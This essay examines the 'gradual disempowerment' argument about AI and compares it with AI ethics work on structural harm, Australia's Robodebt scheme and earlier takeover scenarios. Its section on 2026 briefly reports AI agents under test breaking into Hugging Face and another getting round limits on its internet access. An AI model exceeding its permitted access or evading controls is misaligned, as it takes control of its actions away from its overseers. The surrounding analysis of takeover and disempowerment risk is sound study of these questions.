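capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused),

where capacity is the ability of people in an institution to challenge AI's recommendations, and D is the share of decisions that AI makes. If AI makes every decision and people never practise, capacity falls by 17% a year, and after ten years only about 16% remains. If AI makes half the decisions and people keep practising, about two thirds remains.

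Sahoo finds that institutions lose the ability to recover after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years with other settings, and presents the existence of such a threshold as a robust result. But the equation leaves out training, hiring and reform, so capacity can never rise and must shrink whenever AI makes any decisions. The model therefore assumes the irreversibility it appears to demonstrate, and is open to the same objection that Jedlička makes to gradual scenarios.

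Sahoo's historical evidence doesn't help show whether societies would notice and correct a loss of influence, because its percentages can't be right. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from 150 billion dollars in 2007 to 92 billion in 2024, or from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. But 150 billion dollars was only about a twentieth of the federal budget in 2007.

Two of Sahoo's ideas hold up despite these problems. One is that a formal right to complain can make matters worse if complaints almost never succeed, because it makes decisions look accountable. The other is that governments respond to events that attract attention, so they may react strongly to AI and still neglect slow losses of influence. The events of 2026 give some idea of whether that is happening.

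### What institutions did in 2026

The strongest reactions followed accidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. In September, another agent got round the limits on its internet access. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported that month.

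These pauses are evidence of correcting feedback. A leading company noticed a problem and slowed down despite some disadvantage to itself, contrary to the simplest version of the argument from competition. But OpenAI was responding to agents that broke out of their limits, and it would have no reason to pause over an agent that stays within its limits and does an employee's job well.

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month. The accord has no legal force. Illinois had passed a law on AI audits in July. Audits can reveal dangerous systems and careless management, so they mainly address accidents and misuse. They would address the loss of human influence only if auditors also asked how many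 important decisions a company had handed to AI and whether anyone could still reverse them.

The European Union went further by legislating, and in August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include harm to society as a whole, so the Commission could in principle ask about people's loss of influence, but companies that provide the most capable models are mostly required to test them, secure them and report serious incidents.

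The Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, come closer to the question because they require human oversight. The EU has postponed those rules until December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. It began to enforce its rules on models while delaying the ones that keep people involved in decisions about other people. This fits Sahoo's prediction, although governments also delay rules for ordinary reasons, such as industry complaints about cost.

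China has acted on a concern much closer to the cultural part of the argument. Its rules on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect on 15 July, and ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable custom humanlike agents, according to a July 2026 report in the South China Morning Post. The rules are a fast response to machines that replace human company, but they also shift the burden, because they give more control over private conversation to a state that already has a great deal.

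None of these reactions amounts to a social singularity in Jedlička's sense. They changed some schedules and added some rules, but companies are still developing AI in much the same direction. But they are only weak evidence that societies would fail to notice a gradual loss of influence, since it isn't clear that a large loss has happened yet.

Responses to slow changes will be more informative. In October 2026, WXXI News reported that a New York State commission was examining how AI affects the workforce. If its work led legislators to pass a law, without waiting for a disaster, that protected workers' bargaining power at real cost to employers, that would be the kind of correction Kulveit and colleagues doubt will happen.

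## Whose interests today's institutions serve

People can only win back influence they once had. *Gradual Disempowerment* starts from the premise that societal systems are fairly well aligned with human interests today, but adds in a footnote that it is not arguing that these systems are just. The two statements are compatible, since a hospital, for example, can keep most of a city healthy and still turn away people who lack the right papers.

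Many AI ethics scholars, however, would object that "humanity" doesn't hold influence as a single group. Some people have a great deal and others hardly any, and particular firms and public agencies gain from the difference. On this view, many people are already disempowered, and the word "humanity" obscures this.

As of October 2026, no AI ethics scholar appears to have published a reply to *Gradual Disempowerment* that objects to its view of whom today's institutions serve, so this objection has to be put together from work on other subjects. The paper has direct critics, among them Jedlička and several commenters on AI safety forums, but they mostly dispute whether events would unfold as the paper describes. Krook (2025), whom Jedlička cites, refers directly to the gradual hypothesis but accepts it, and expects human autonomy to decline slowly and irrevocably.

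### The people behind the word "humanity"

In *Algorithmic injustice* (2021), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues that work on harmful algorithms should start from the people they harm most. Faced with a biased system, she would first ask what it is for, who benefits and who is harmed, whereas researchers usually ask how to make its data more representative. She also asks, following the computer scientist Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, how AI is shifting power between the most and the least privileged.

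One of her examples is software that detects dark-skinned pedestrians less accurately than others. A carmaker could improve it by adding photographs of dark-skinned people, which would make them safer. If a police force used the same photographs to improve its street cameras, the software would be just as fair by the usual measure, but dark-skinned people would be easier to track.

Birhane starts with marginalised people because they suffer most of the harm and because their experience makes them better at recognising it. The second reason matters for the premise about today's institutions, because people whom an institution serves well may be poor judges of whether it serves everyone. This is a reason to ask marginalised people, but it doesn't guarantee a right answer. Birhane acknowledges that algorithmic harms can be invisible to the affected communities as well as to the designers.

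Birhane and Cummins (2019) make an earlier and shorter version of the argument in *Algorithmic Injustices*, and add that what a society considers fair changes over time. This makes it risky to assume that present institutions should be preserved. In 1900 most women in Europe and America could not vote, and the men who ran those countries might sincerely have called their institutions fairly well aligned with human interests. A policy of preserving the existing distribution of influence would have left that influence with those men.

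*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) makes a related argument about the robot rights debate, that the people most affected by algorithms are often those already excluded by dominant ideas of "the human". It criticizes concern for machines at the expense of people, which hardly describes Kulveit and colleagues, so only its point about who counts as human applies to their argument.

*The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) comes closest to combining the two ways of thinking. Colonial powers depended on labour and resources from the regions they ruled, but an economy run by AGI may need neither. Much of the Global South would then be "bypassed" rather than exploited. In a mining region, for example, a company that once paid badly and broke strikes might leave, and workers would have no employer to strike against. The essay also describes a hopeful future in which AGI makes expertise, education and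 health care cheap everywhere, but it doesn't estimate how likely either outcome is.

Kulveit and colleagues would recognise the mechanism, since people lose influence here because nobody needs their work. But the starting point is very different, because colonial rulers needed their subjects' labour and often took it by force. People who could never refuse to work did not have the bargain that implicit alignment describes, although others did.

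### Who gains

AI ethics scholars also ask who benefits, and have tried to measure it. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) traced how research on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, ends up in surveillance. They collected more than 19,000 papers published at a leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. They then searched the patents for words that indicate surveillance.

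Among papers cited by patents, the share cited by at least one surveillance patent rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. Of the 100 papers and 100 patents that the team read closely, 90% described technology that extracts data about people, and 68% concerned bodies or body parts, most often faces. Only 1% dealt solely with things that weren't human.

A patent is only a claim to an idea, so these figures don't show how many cameras are used to watch people, and a word search will sometimes misclassify a patent. But researchers and inventors described these uses in their own papers and patents, which makes it hard to argue that outsiders misused innocent research.

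Elite universities and large technology companies produced much of the research that surveillance patents cite. Large technology companies have also become more prominent in AI research generally. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), found that their presence in the machine-learning papers it examined rose from 11% to 58%.

However, Kalluri and colleagues describe a fieldwide norm, not the work of a few rogue institutions. Whenever an institution, country or subfield produced computer vision papers that patents cited, most of those papers fed into surveillance patents. This resembles the account in *Gradual Disempowerment* in that thousands of researchers contributed to a shift in power that few of them would have chosen. The difference is that this shift benefited whoever owns the patents and operates the cameras.

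Some writers in AI ethics doubt that those who benefit from AI now will keep benefiting. Bahrami (2025), in *AIgemony*, compares the power imbalances that AI creates with hegemony, the dominance of a ruling group whose ideas other people come to accept as normal. He argues that these imbalances are unstable and don't automatically benefit the ruling elite. If he is right, the firms that gain from AI today could later lose control as well, much as Kulveit and colleagues predict.

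### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how particular people can lose influence to an automated system. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI in the modern sense. From 2016 the government used software to look for welfare recipients it might have overpaid. The software typically took a person's yearly income from the tax office, divided it evenly into fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

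Suppose a woman earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then earns nothing and claims a benefit in the second half (the numbers and the benefit rules are invented). Her average over the year is 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so the software counts 1,000 dollars of income in each of the 13 fortnights for which she truthfully reported nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100, she appears to owe 450 dollars for each of those fortnights, or 5,850 dollars in total. The law required the government to use what she actually earned in each fortnight, which would have produced no debt.

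Officials had previously checked such mismatches by hand and investigated about 20,000 cases a year. Under the new scheme the government sent about 20,000 letters a week. Recipients had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier, and the government passed many debts to private collectors. Families later told a royal commission that relatives had killed themselves after receiving demands.

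*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) defines influence over AI as the practical ability to shape its important aims, challenge its decisions and revise the arrangements that govern it. These three abilities help describe what these people lost, and the table applies them to Robodebt.

| Ability | What happened | What helped to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping the aims | Ministers wanted to save more than a billion dollars, and recipients had no say | A change of government in 2022, followed by a royal commission |
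| Challenging decisions | Recipients had to disprove their debts, and those who won at a tribunal won only for themselves | A test case that Victoria Legal Aid brought to the Federal Court in 2019 |
| Revising the arrangements | The department kept using averages after tribunal members had rejected them | The government stopped relying on averages alone in 2019 and promised refunds in 2020 |

The department didn't appeal against the tribunal decisions, so for several years no court ruled on the method. In 2021 the judge who approved a settlement for the victims found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.7 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. In its 2023 report, the royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

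The scheme resembles the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues in several ways. The government replaced human judgment with something cheaper to pursue a goal it already had. Because recipients depended on public money, the government also had leverage over them. Nobody had to design a system to deprive people of influence, because it was enough that the government cared more about saving money than about checking.

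The differences are at least as important. The welfare department had no rival that could have driven it out of business for continuing to check by hand, so competition can't explain its decision to automate. The loss also fell on one group, while most Australians kept the influence they had. Few of the victims had any economic leverage, but they got redress with the help of legal aid lawyers, journalists, judges and voters.

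Like the pensions that democracies pay, this correction counts against the idea that institutions protect only people whose work they need, though Australia still needed most of its workers. A defender of the gradual disempowerment argument could also point out that the correction took over three years in a country with independent courts, even though the method was obviously wrong, and that a less obvious mistake might have lasted much longer.

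### What a fairer distribution would leave unsolved

Robodebt caused a serious but not permanent loss of influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose influence over where civilisation is heading and permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. The obvious reply to the objection from AI ethics is therefore that today's unequal influence and the permanent loss of all human influence are different problems. Someone could think today's institutions deeply unjust and still fear that permanent loss.

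Solving the first problem wouldn't necessarily solve the second. A cooperative of 100 members with equal shares and votes could let AI make a few more decisions each year, because it makes them well and the members find meetings tedious, until after twenty years no member understands the business well enough to overrule it. The members would all have lost influence equally, and they may have approved every step.

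In a hypothetical society of two people, one way to score their influence is to add it together. Another is to add the square roots of each person's influence, which gives more weight to whoever has less.

| Situation | First person | Second person | Simple total | Total of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 81 | 1 | 82 | 10 |
| More equal | 36 | 36 | 72 | 12 |
| First person shuts out the second | 81 | 0 | 81 | 9 |
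| Equal, after AI has taken over most decisions | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The simple total hardly changes when the second person loses everything, which is why AI ethics scholars dislike speaking of human influence as a whole. But the last row does badly on both scores despite being perfectly equal, so one can care about justice without ignoring the loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Some researchers are trying to build both concerns into AI. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that AI systems pursue a fair aggregate of people's power, now and in the future, where power means the capability to bring about whatever conditions they might want. It defends a duty to empower others, especially those who have little power. The square roots above are a much cruder version of the idea. A company or government would still have to be willing to adopt any such objective,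 and the most powerful ones may have the least reason to.

Inequality also affects the risk of gradual disempowerment. If a handful of executives decide how a country uses AI, everyone could lose influence because those few make a mistake or lose control. More people can object if millions share those decisions. This protection can fail, as the cooperative shows, but it is still worth having. Fairer institutions are therefore probably a partial remedy for gradual disempowerment as well as good in themselves.

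People within AI safety have raised similar concerns. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales lists several forms disempowerment could take, including a group of people using AI to seize power from everyone else. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that the paper's scenario is plausible if AI systems reliably do what their designers intend, but worries that some people would use such systems to gain far more power than others. *Human empowerment in an AI society*, a post that builds on the paper, describes disempowerment as already happening wherever people lose influence over their lives. Sometimes a few actors gain, as in an authoritarian regime, and sometimes everyone ends up in a situation that nobody wanted.

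Whether anyone gains from gradual disempowerment may make little difference to a person who had no influence to begin with, but it greatly affects the remedy. If somebody has gained, other people can tax, sue or vote against them. If nobody has, there may be no opponent to defeat, and people would have to change the rules that made each step seem sensible.

### Incentives and responsibility

Kulveit and colleagues attribute most of the loss of human influence to incentives. Critics may suspect that this excuses powerful people too easily, since a chief executive who dismisses half the staff can blame the market.

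The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff offers a way to think about structures that doesn't excuse anyone. The final chapter of his book *The Ethics of AI* (2025), "Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI", describes structures as lasting patterns of power that emerge from many individual decisions, each of which may be rational or even fun for the person making it. The resulting harm is often visible only in the aggregate. Kulveit and colleagues could agree with this part of his account.

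Mühlhoff insists that seeing structures means neither blaming the victims nor absolving the perpetrators. People absolve perpetrators when they treat each contribution as too small to matter and overlook how the contributors benefit from the whole. He would ask of any AI system who gains power, who is exploited, who is heard and what business model lies behind it.

He also objects to describing AI systems as autonomous agents that have joined human society. He thinks the description is false, but he objects mainly because it draws attention away from the companies behind the systems. He cares less about aligning AI with human values than about aligning the corporations that build and use it, by which he means regulating them democratically.

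Applying Mühlhoff's questions to *Gradual Disempowerment* would mean rewriting many of its sentences. "AI systems replace workers" would become "employers replace workers with AI systems". This is usually an improvement, because it reminds readers that somebody could have decided otherwise, but it becomes harder to do as the scenario goes on. In Kulveit's example of a foundation that AI trustees run for ever, the founder can no longer redirect the money and nobody receives it, so the foundation may serve nobody's interests. Mühlhoff's questions work best while people are still in charge, which is also when the answers are most useful.

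How far an incentive excuses someone depends on what else she could have done. A shop owner who would go bankrupt without AI has little choice about using it, but she can choose whether to support a law that would bind her competitors too. A firm that adopts AI because of competition can't use the same excuse for paying lobbyists to defeat such a law. So even when the market leaves firms no room to act alone, people can reasonably hold them responsible for some decisions.

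The royal commission into Robodebt described a department under pressure to deliver savings, and in a sealed chapter it recommended that the authorities consider civil or criminal action against individuals. Lawyers inside the government had warned in 2014 that the method might be unlawful without new legislation. Although the pressure to save money explains why the warning was unwelcome, it doesn't explain why so many people with the authority to act on it failed to do so.

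Kulveit and colleagues are right that replacing bad people is not enough. If the government had dismissed every official involved but kept the same savings target and lack of checks, their successors might have done something similar. But the paper's account of incentives would be more useful if it also identified who could change each incentive and what those people gain by leaving it alone.

### Lazar on looking ahead

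Most of the AI ethics work discussed so far relies on evidence of harm that has already happened, and waiting for such evidence is dangerous if the harm can't be undone. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (April 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar defends trying to identify ethical problems before a technology causes them. The essay came out three months after *Gradual Disempowerment* and doesn't cite it, but takes a position between the two sides.

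Lazar accepts much of what critics say about speculation. He thinks a lot of writing on existential risk is deterministic, because its writers claim to know how superintelligent AI would turn out without knowing anything about the world it enters. He also says that writers who consider only the worst outcomes offer no guidance for the more likely worlds in which people survive but society changes irreversibly. *Gradual Disempowerment* tries to fill that gap.

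He is equally critical of refusing to look ahead. He argues that discriminatory algorithms have so far done less damage than readers of the research might have expected, partly because researchers exposed the danger early and proposed remedies. This is plausible but hard to prove, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings. Robodebt complicates his argument. Although the scheme didn't use machine learning, the government was also warned about it early and went ahead anyway.

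Lazar proposes limiting speculation to futures within a *technological horizon*, meaning those we can understand reasonably well from today's AI and institutions. Ethicists should identify features of a plausible system that make particular harms or benefits more likely in a given setting, rather than predict how everything will turn out. For example, AI agents will probably concentrate power further because they will enter an economy that large platforms already dominate, but platforms won't necessarily control everyone's agents.

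*Gradual Disempowerment* does fairly well by this standard in its early steps. Its claim that a state funded by AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens concerns a particular feature in a particular setting. It does less well when it combines such claims into a forecast about the economy, culture and the state. Lazar is surprisingly tolerant of this. He thinks that AI which transforms every sector would be hard to study one piece at a time, and that it is better to explain how society would reach that point than simply to imagine the result. Kulveit and colleagues offer such an explanation, whatever its faults.

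Lazar also shares some of their worries. He argues that a superintelligent AI could be safe and aligned and still be disastrous for democracy, because it would relieve people of control over their lives. People who relied on it to solve their problems might lose the ability to solve them themselves. He adds that existing moral and political theories assume people are roughly equal, vulnerable to one another and dependent on one another, and that transformative AI could undermine all three conditions. Mutual dependence is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call implicit alignment, although Lazar treats the loss of that dependence as a problem for political theory as well as for political power.

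Lazar's method can support the gradual disempowerment argument only if transformative AI resembles today's systems and arrives while the rest of the world looks more or less as it does now. He thinks both assumptions are reasonable because he sees a real chance of such AI within a decade. If people keep outperforming AI in many jobs for fifty years, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, today's institutions will be a much poorer guide to the ones that AI eventually changes. Some may be fairer by then, and others may have stopped serving most people for reasons unrelated to AI.

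## Earlier work on structural harms and the dispute over credit

Scholars were writing about slow, unintended harm from technology long before Kulveit and colleagues published their argument in January 2025, so people who know that work may suspect that they gave an old idea a new name. Their idea has four parts: the loss builds up slowly, it needs no malicious AI, people lose influence, and they can't get it back. An earlier work that contains all four has a good claim to have come first. Many works contain only the first two, which are too general to support that claim.

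### Butler's machines of 1863

One possible precursor is "Darwin among the Machines", which the novelist Samuel Butler published in a newspaper in June 1863. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) begins a short history of the fear of machines with Butler.

Butler argued that machines were developing far faster than living things and people were becoming more subservient to them every day. No machine in his article plots or rebels, and he expected people to end up like horses and dogs, well looked after by owners who found them useful. He proposed destroying every machine, but added that if this already seemed impossible, people's servitude had begun. The article is partly a joke, but it contains all four parts. Its people live comfortably, so their disempowerment is relative, not absolute.

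Butler thought machines would treat people kindly because they would always need people to feed and repair them, whereas Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that the danger starts when institutions no longer need people. Butler's comparison with horses fits poorly with implicit alignment, since owners needed their horses and fed them but gave them no say in anything. The later collapse in the number of working horses, once engines could replace them, fits the 2025 argument better.

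### Harm without a culprit

In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who study how to govern AI, published a classification of AI risks that gave harm of this kind its own category. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, uses it to separate misuse and accidents from *systemic* harm. A cyberattack planned with AI is misuse, and a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian because of a flaw is an accident. Systemic harm consists of diffuse changes, such as falling wages when firms automate, that result from the actions of many people and organisations rather than from any single agent or event.

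This category includes gradual disempowerment, but also many milder problems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe can take credit for drawing attention to the category, but not for predicting that people would permanently lose control of their institutions.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano came much closer in a forum post of the same year, *What Failure Looks Like*. In the first of its two scenarios, AI becomes very good at achieving whatever people can measure, but much of what they want is hard to measure. A police force might reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing crime, and an investor might grow richer on paper while losing real control over resources. People gradually lose the ability to correct this because their reasoning can't compete with that of the AI systems. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Christiano's phrase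 for this ending, "going out with a whimper", and treats the 2025 paper as further support for his prediction.

This scenario has all four parts, but its cause is different. The failure Christiano describes begins with a technical problem, the difficulty of training AI to pursue aims that nobody can measure. The danger Kulveit and colleagues describe would remain even if developers solved that problem, because obedient AI could still serve institutions instead of people. A sceptical commenter in the forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* called this difference important.

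Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's 2023 classification of large-scale AI risks contains the closest match for the economic part of the argument. In one of its stories, companies automate their management because automated companies make deals faster. These companies come to trade mainly with one another, and nobody can stop them. They gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, until humans go extinct. Competition leads to this outcome without any AI system having harm as a goal.

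Dominic Leggett gives AI an even smaller role in his 2021 paper *Feeding the Beast*. He argues that the superintelligent machine people fear may already exist as corporate capitalism.

*Gradual Disempowerment* discusses Christiano, Critch and Russell, and Leggett in a section on earlier work. Its conference abstract modestly describes Kulveit and colleagues as "developing the concept" of gradual disempowerment. Readers in AI safety also recognised the idea. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* and said he had been trying to make a version of the argument for some time.

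### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to connect the harms that AI ethics scholars study with existential risk. She contrasts the *decisive* hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event destroys humanity or its prospects, as when a superintelligent AI pursues some goal at everyone's expense, with the *accumulative* hypothesis. In the second, AI causes a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's resilience, until an event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this process to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

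For example, suppose a country can absorb a shock of 10 units (the numbers are invented). Harms from AI reduce this capacity by 1 unit a year, and repairs restore 0.6. After 15 years the country can absorb a shock of 4 units. A blackout of size 5 would have caused a bad week at the start, but now it makes the country collapse. Until the blackout, someone who checked only whether the country was still functioning would have seen little wrong.

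Kasirzadeh borrows her method from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complicated whole affect one another. An initial disturbance spreads through connected parts, grows as failures reinforce each other, and can push the whole across a threshold. She applies this to the economy, politics and the military. In one of her examples, a government increases its surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Each round of this weakens democracy.

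Her main scenario is set in 2040, and she calls it the "perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of the risks that combine in it:

- **Manipulation.** AI assistants adapt propaganda to each person's prejudices and keep adjusting it. Fabricated material becomes so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible.
- **Insecurity.** Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People can no longer be sure that a message from a friend is real.
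- **Surveillance and the erosion of trust.** Democracies adopt methods that used to be typical of authoritarian states. Citizens censor themselves because somebody might be watching.
- **Economic destabilisation.** Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A universal basic income falls short, partly because companies resist the taxes it would need. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and trade has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.
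- **Rights infringement.** Constant data collection destroys privacy, and AI profiling exposes people to discrimination that they can't see or challenge.

Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. AI had already made financial markets unstable, and now they collapse. People riot, and years of disinformation have left them too divided to cooperate. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more mistakes because conditions have become unfamiliar. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

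The economic part of this scenario closely resembles *Gradual Disempowerment*, since companies use their wealth to block the policy that would have protected people from automation. But society breaks down in Kasirzadeh's scenario, while in Kulveit and colleagues' it might run extremely well, with a reliable power supply and rapid growth, as people's say in it shrinks. Keeping people in charge of every decision might therefore not prevent the blackout, and monitoring the power grid's resilience would not show whether voters still influenced their government.

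The perfect storm scenario has no malicious AI but many malicious people, including criminals, propagandists and bioterrorists. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, requires neither, so better policing would do less to prevent it than to prevent the perfect storm.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected. She cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it does little to show that the damage would be irreversible. Irreversibility is the weakest part of her hypothesis, and the part that Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

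She also considers the complaint that so many interacting harms are too complicated to predict. She answers that society is that complicated, and that researchers should monitor how close it is to critical thresholds. This is reasonable, but she leaves finding the thresholds to later work. She claims only that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one.

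Her hypothesis clearly came earlier, since the first version of her paper appeared in January 2024, a year before *Gradual Disempowerment*, which cites it. She later revised the paper for *Philosophical Studies*, and the revised text lists a web page that she consulted on 29 December 2024, so some details of the scenario may be almost as recent as *Gradual Disempowerment*.

### What was left to discover

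The AI ethics research discussed in the previous section predates Kasirzadeh's paper and has a different emphasis. Both Birhane and Kalluri et al. describe harm that builds up without malicious AI, but in their accounts some people lose influence to other people, and they don't claim the loss is permanent. The table compares these works with the others on all four points.

| Work | Slow build-up | No malicious AI | Loss of influence | Permanence |
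|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | Yes | Yes | Yes, although machines still need people | Yes |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe's systemic harm | Usually | Yes | One possible result among many | Not required |
| Christiano's first scenario | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Critch and Russell's automated companies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through extinction |
| Birhane; Kalluri and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Some people lose it to others | Not claimed |
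| Kasirzadeh | Yes, then a trigger | Yes, but malicious people | One harm among several | Yes |

All four parts had therefore appeared together in a newspaper in 1863 and in AI safety work by 2019. The claim that the basic idea was not new is correct, but the closest earlier versions appeared outside AI ethics.

The 2025 paper contributes more through the idea of implicit alignment, which it applies to culture and the state as well as the economy. Even this idea has predecessors, such as the theory of the rentier state and Garfinkel's 2021 argument about workers' political power. Kulveit and colleagues' main addition was to combine these arguments and explain how a loss in one part of society could make it harder to resist losses elsewhere. A reader who knew only Christiano's post would still learn a good deal from the paper.

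A commenter raised the same question in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, writing that people had long been losing influence to bureaucracies and corporations and that AI would continue this trend. The commenter said the authors' summary of the paper failed to explain why AI was different. One of the authors replied that AI removes these organisations' need to keep at least some people happy and healthy enough to run them. Another reply from the authors' side added that a bureaucracy staffed by people can only do what people can think of and are willing to carry out.

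The commenter accepted that the full paper covers this, but still thought everything up to the last step would look the same as before. If so, historians and sociologists of bureaucracy have been studying most of the process for decades, and their work should help predict its earlier stages, though the authors' reply explains why it might not predict the last one.

### What the bibliography leaves out

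The arXiv version of *Gradual Disempowerment* also cites work from outside AI safety, by economists such as Korinek and Stiglitz, and by Kasirzadeh, Leggett, Teo, Hildebrandt and Gillespie. But it cites nothing by nine of the best-known critics of AI and the data industry: Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Abeba Birhane, Ruha Benjamin, Safiya Noble, Virginia Eubanks, Kate Crawford, Nick Couldry and Shoshana Zuboff. All nine have written about discrimination, surveillance or corporate power in data-driven systems.

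The list also omits Langdon Winner, whose *Autonomous Technology* is a standard work on the idea of technology out of control, although it includes Dafoe's discussion of whether technology determines what societies do. More surprisingly, it omits the article by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who work on problems close to the paper's own. This second omission counts against the simplest explanation, that AI safety researchers read one another and ignore everyone else.

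Kulveit and colleagues had less space to discuss earlier work in the ICML version, which is 11 pages long, than in the arXiv version, which is 19. The ICML abstract contrasts their idea with the "abrupt takeover scenarios commonly discussed in AI safety". This is accurate, but it presents the idea mainly as a departure from other work in AI safety. The abstract does not mention that scholars outside AI safety had been studying slow and structural harm for years.

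Kasirzadeh also omits earlier work. She cites Gebru, Bender, Crawford and Zuboff, but neither Christiano's post nor Critch and Russell's classification. She notes that the philosopher Toby Ord had contrasted sudden and gradual threats when writing about nuclear weapons and climate change, then says that nobody had made the point about existential risks from AI. Christiano had described a gradual AI catastrophe five years earlier. Her oversight is understandable, because he published on a forum that few philosophers would have searched, but it is a clearer mistake about who came first than anything in the abstract of Kulveit and colleagues.

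Checking a bibliography for names is a crude test, because a different nine scholars could give a different result, and authors can absorb an idea without reading the person who is famous for it. But the test does show that Kulveit and colleagues didn't engage explicitly with some of the most prominent work on how automated systems already affect people's power.

The accusation that AI safety takes up ideas from AI ethics without giving credit is directed at a whole research community. Anyone who wants to apply it to *Gradual Disempowerment* has to argue from the paper's reference list. In the forum discussion of the paper, the most specific complaint about a citation was that it misdescribed Christiano's view. *Gradual Disempowerment* says that he "makes the case that sudden disempowerment is unlikely", but a commenter pointed out that his post includes a sudden scenario as well as a slow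 one. Christiano was arguing against the idea that AI would take its creators by surprise, and he allowed that AI already known to be very powerful might seize control suddenly. The commenter is right, and the paper's authors don't appear to have replied.

### When a citation makes things worse

A dispute in 2023 shows that citing AI ethics scholars doesn't by itself settle a quarrel over credit. That March the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked AI companies in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and two colleagues, to support the claim that AI can pose profound risks to society and humanity.

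The 2021 paper warns about the environmental cost of large language models, the prejudices they pick up from their training data, and people's tendency to mistake fluent text for understanding, but not about machines becoming too intelligent. Within days, its authors published a statement rejecting the letter. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as marking AI-generated media, and pointed out that they had recommended such things themselves. But they thought that fear of imaginary "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these proposals. They wanted attention to go to exploited workers, the taking of people's data and the concentration of power.

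The letter formally credited the people whose work it used, but they were angrier than if it had left them out. They objected that it used their work to support a fear they didn't share and ignored the harms and companies they had written about.

Kulveit and colleagues could have made the same mistake by adding nine names after a sentence about AI and society. To credit those scholars properly, they would have had to say what the scholars argued and where they would disagree with the paper, for example about how well institutions serve people today. Bender and Gebru might also have rejected a citation that used their work to support an argument about existential catastrophe. An author who expects that response should still cite the work but make clear that it supports only part of the argument.

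### Why credit matters

Credit for identifying the problem influences who gets funding. Suppose a foundation has 10 million dollars to spend on preventing a gradual loss of human influence. If its staff think that AI safety researchers discovered the problem, they will probably ask those researchers for proposals and may fund better measurements and AI systems that represent people's interests. If they see it as an extension of what AI ethics scholars have studied for years, they may fund legal aid, investigative journalism and support for people who challenge automated decisions. Both could be good uses of the money, but a foundation that knew only one history of the problem would be less likely to compare them.

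It also influences who has authority. Kasirzadeh describes a 2023 television interview with Hinton, who had left Google to speak openly about existential risk. Hinton said that his concerns "are different" from Gebru's, which he didn't consider "existentially serious". By saying this, such a famous scientist tells journalists and politicians whom to consult about human survival. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, his distinction is mistaken, because the kind of harms Gebru studies could eventually contribute to a catastrophe. People who study those harms would then also be experts on existential risk, even if they disliked the term.

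Which remedy people favor depends partly on which account of the danger they accept. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, similar to international controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for problems that could spread between banks. She wants both, but a government that had heard only about superintelligence might set up central control and assume that was enough.

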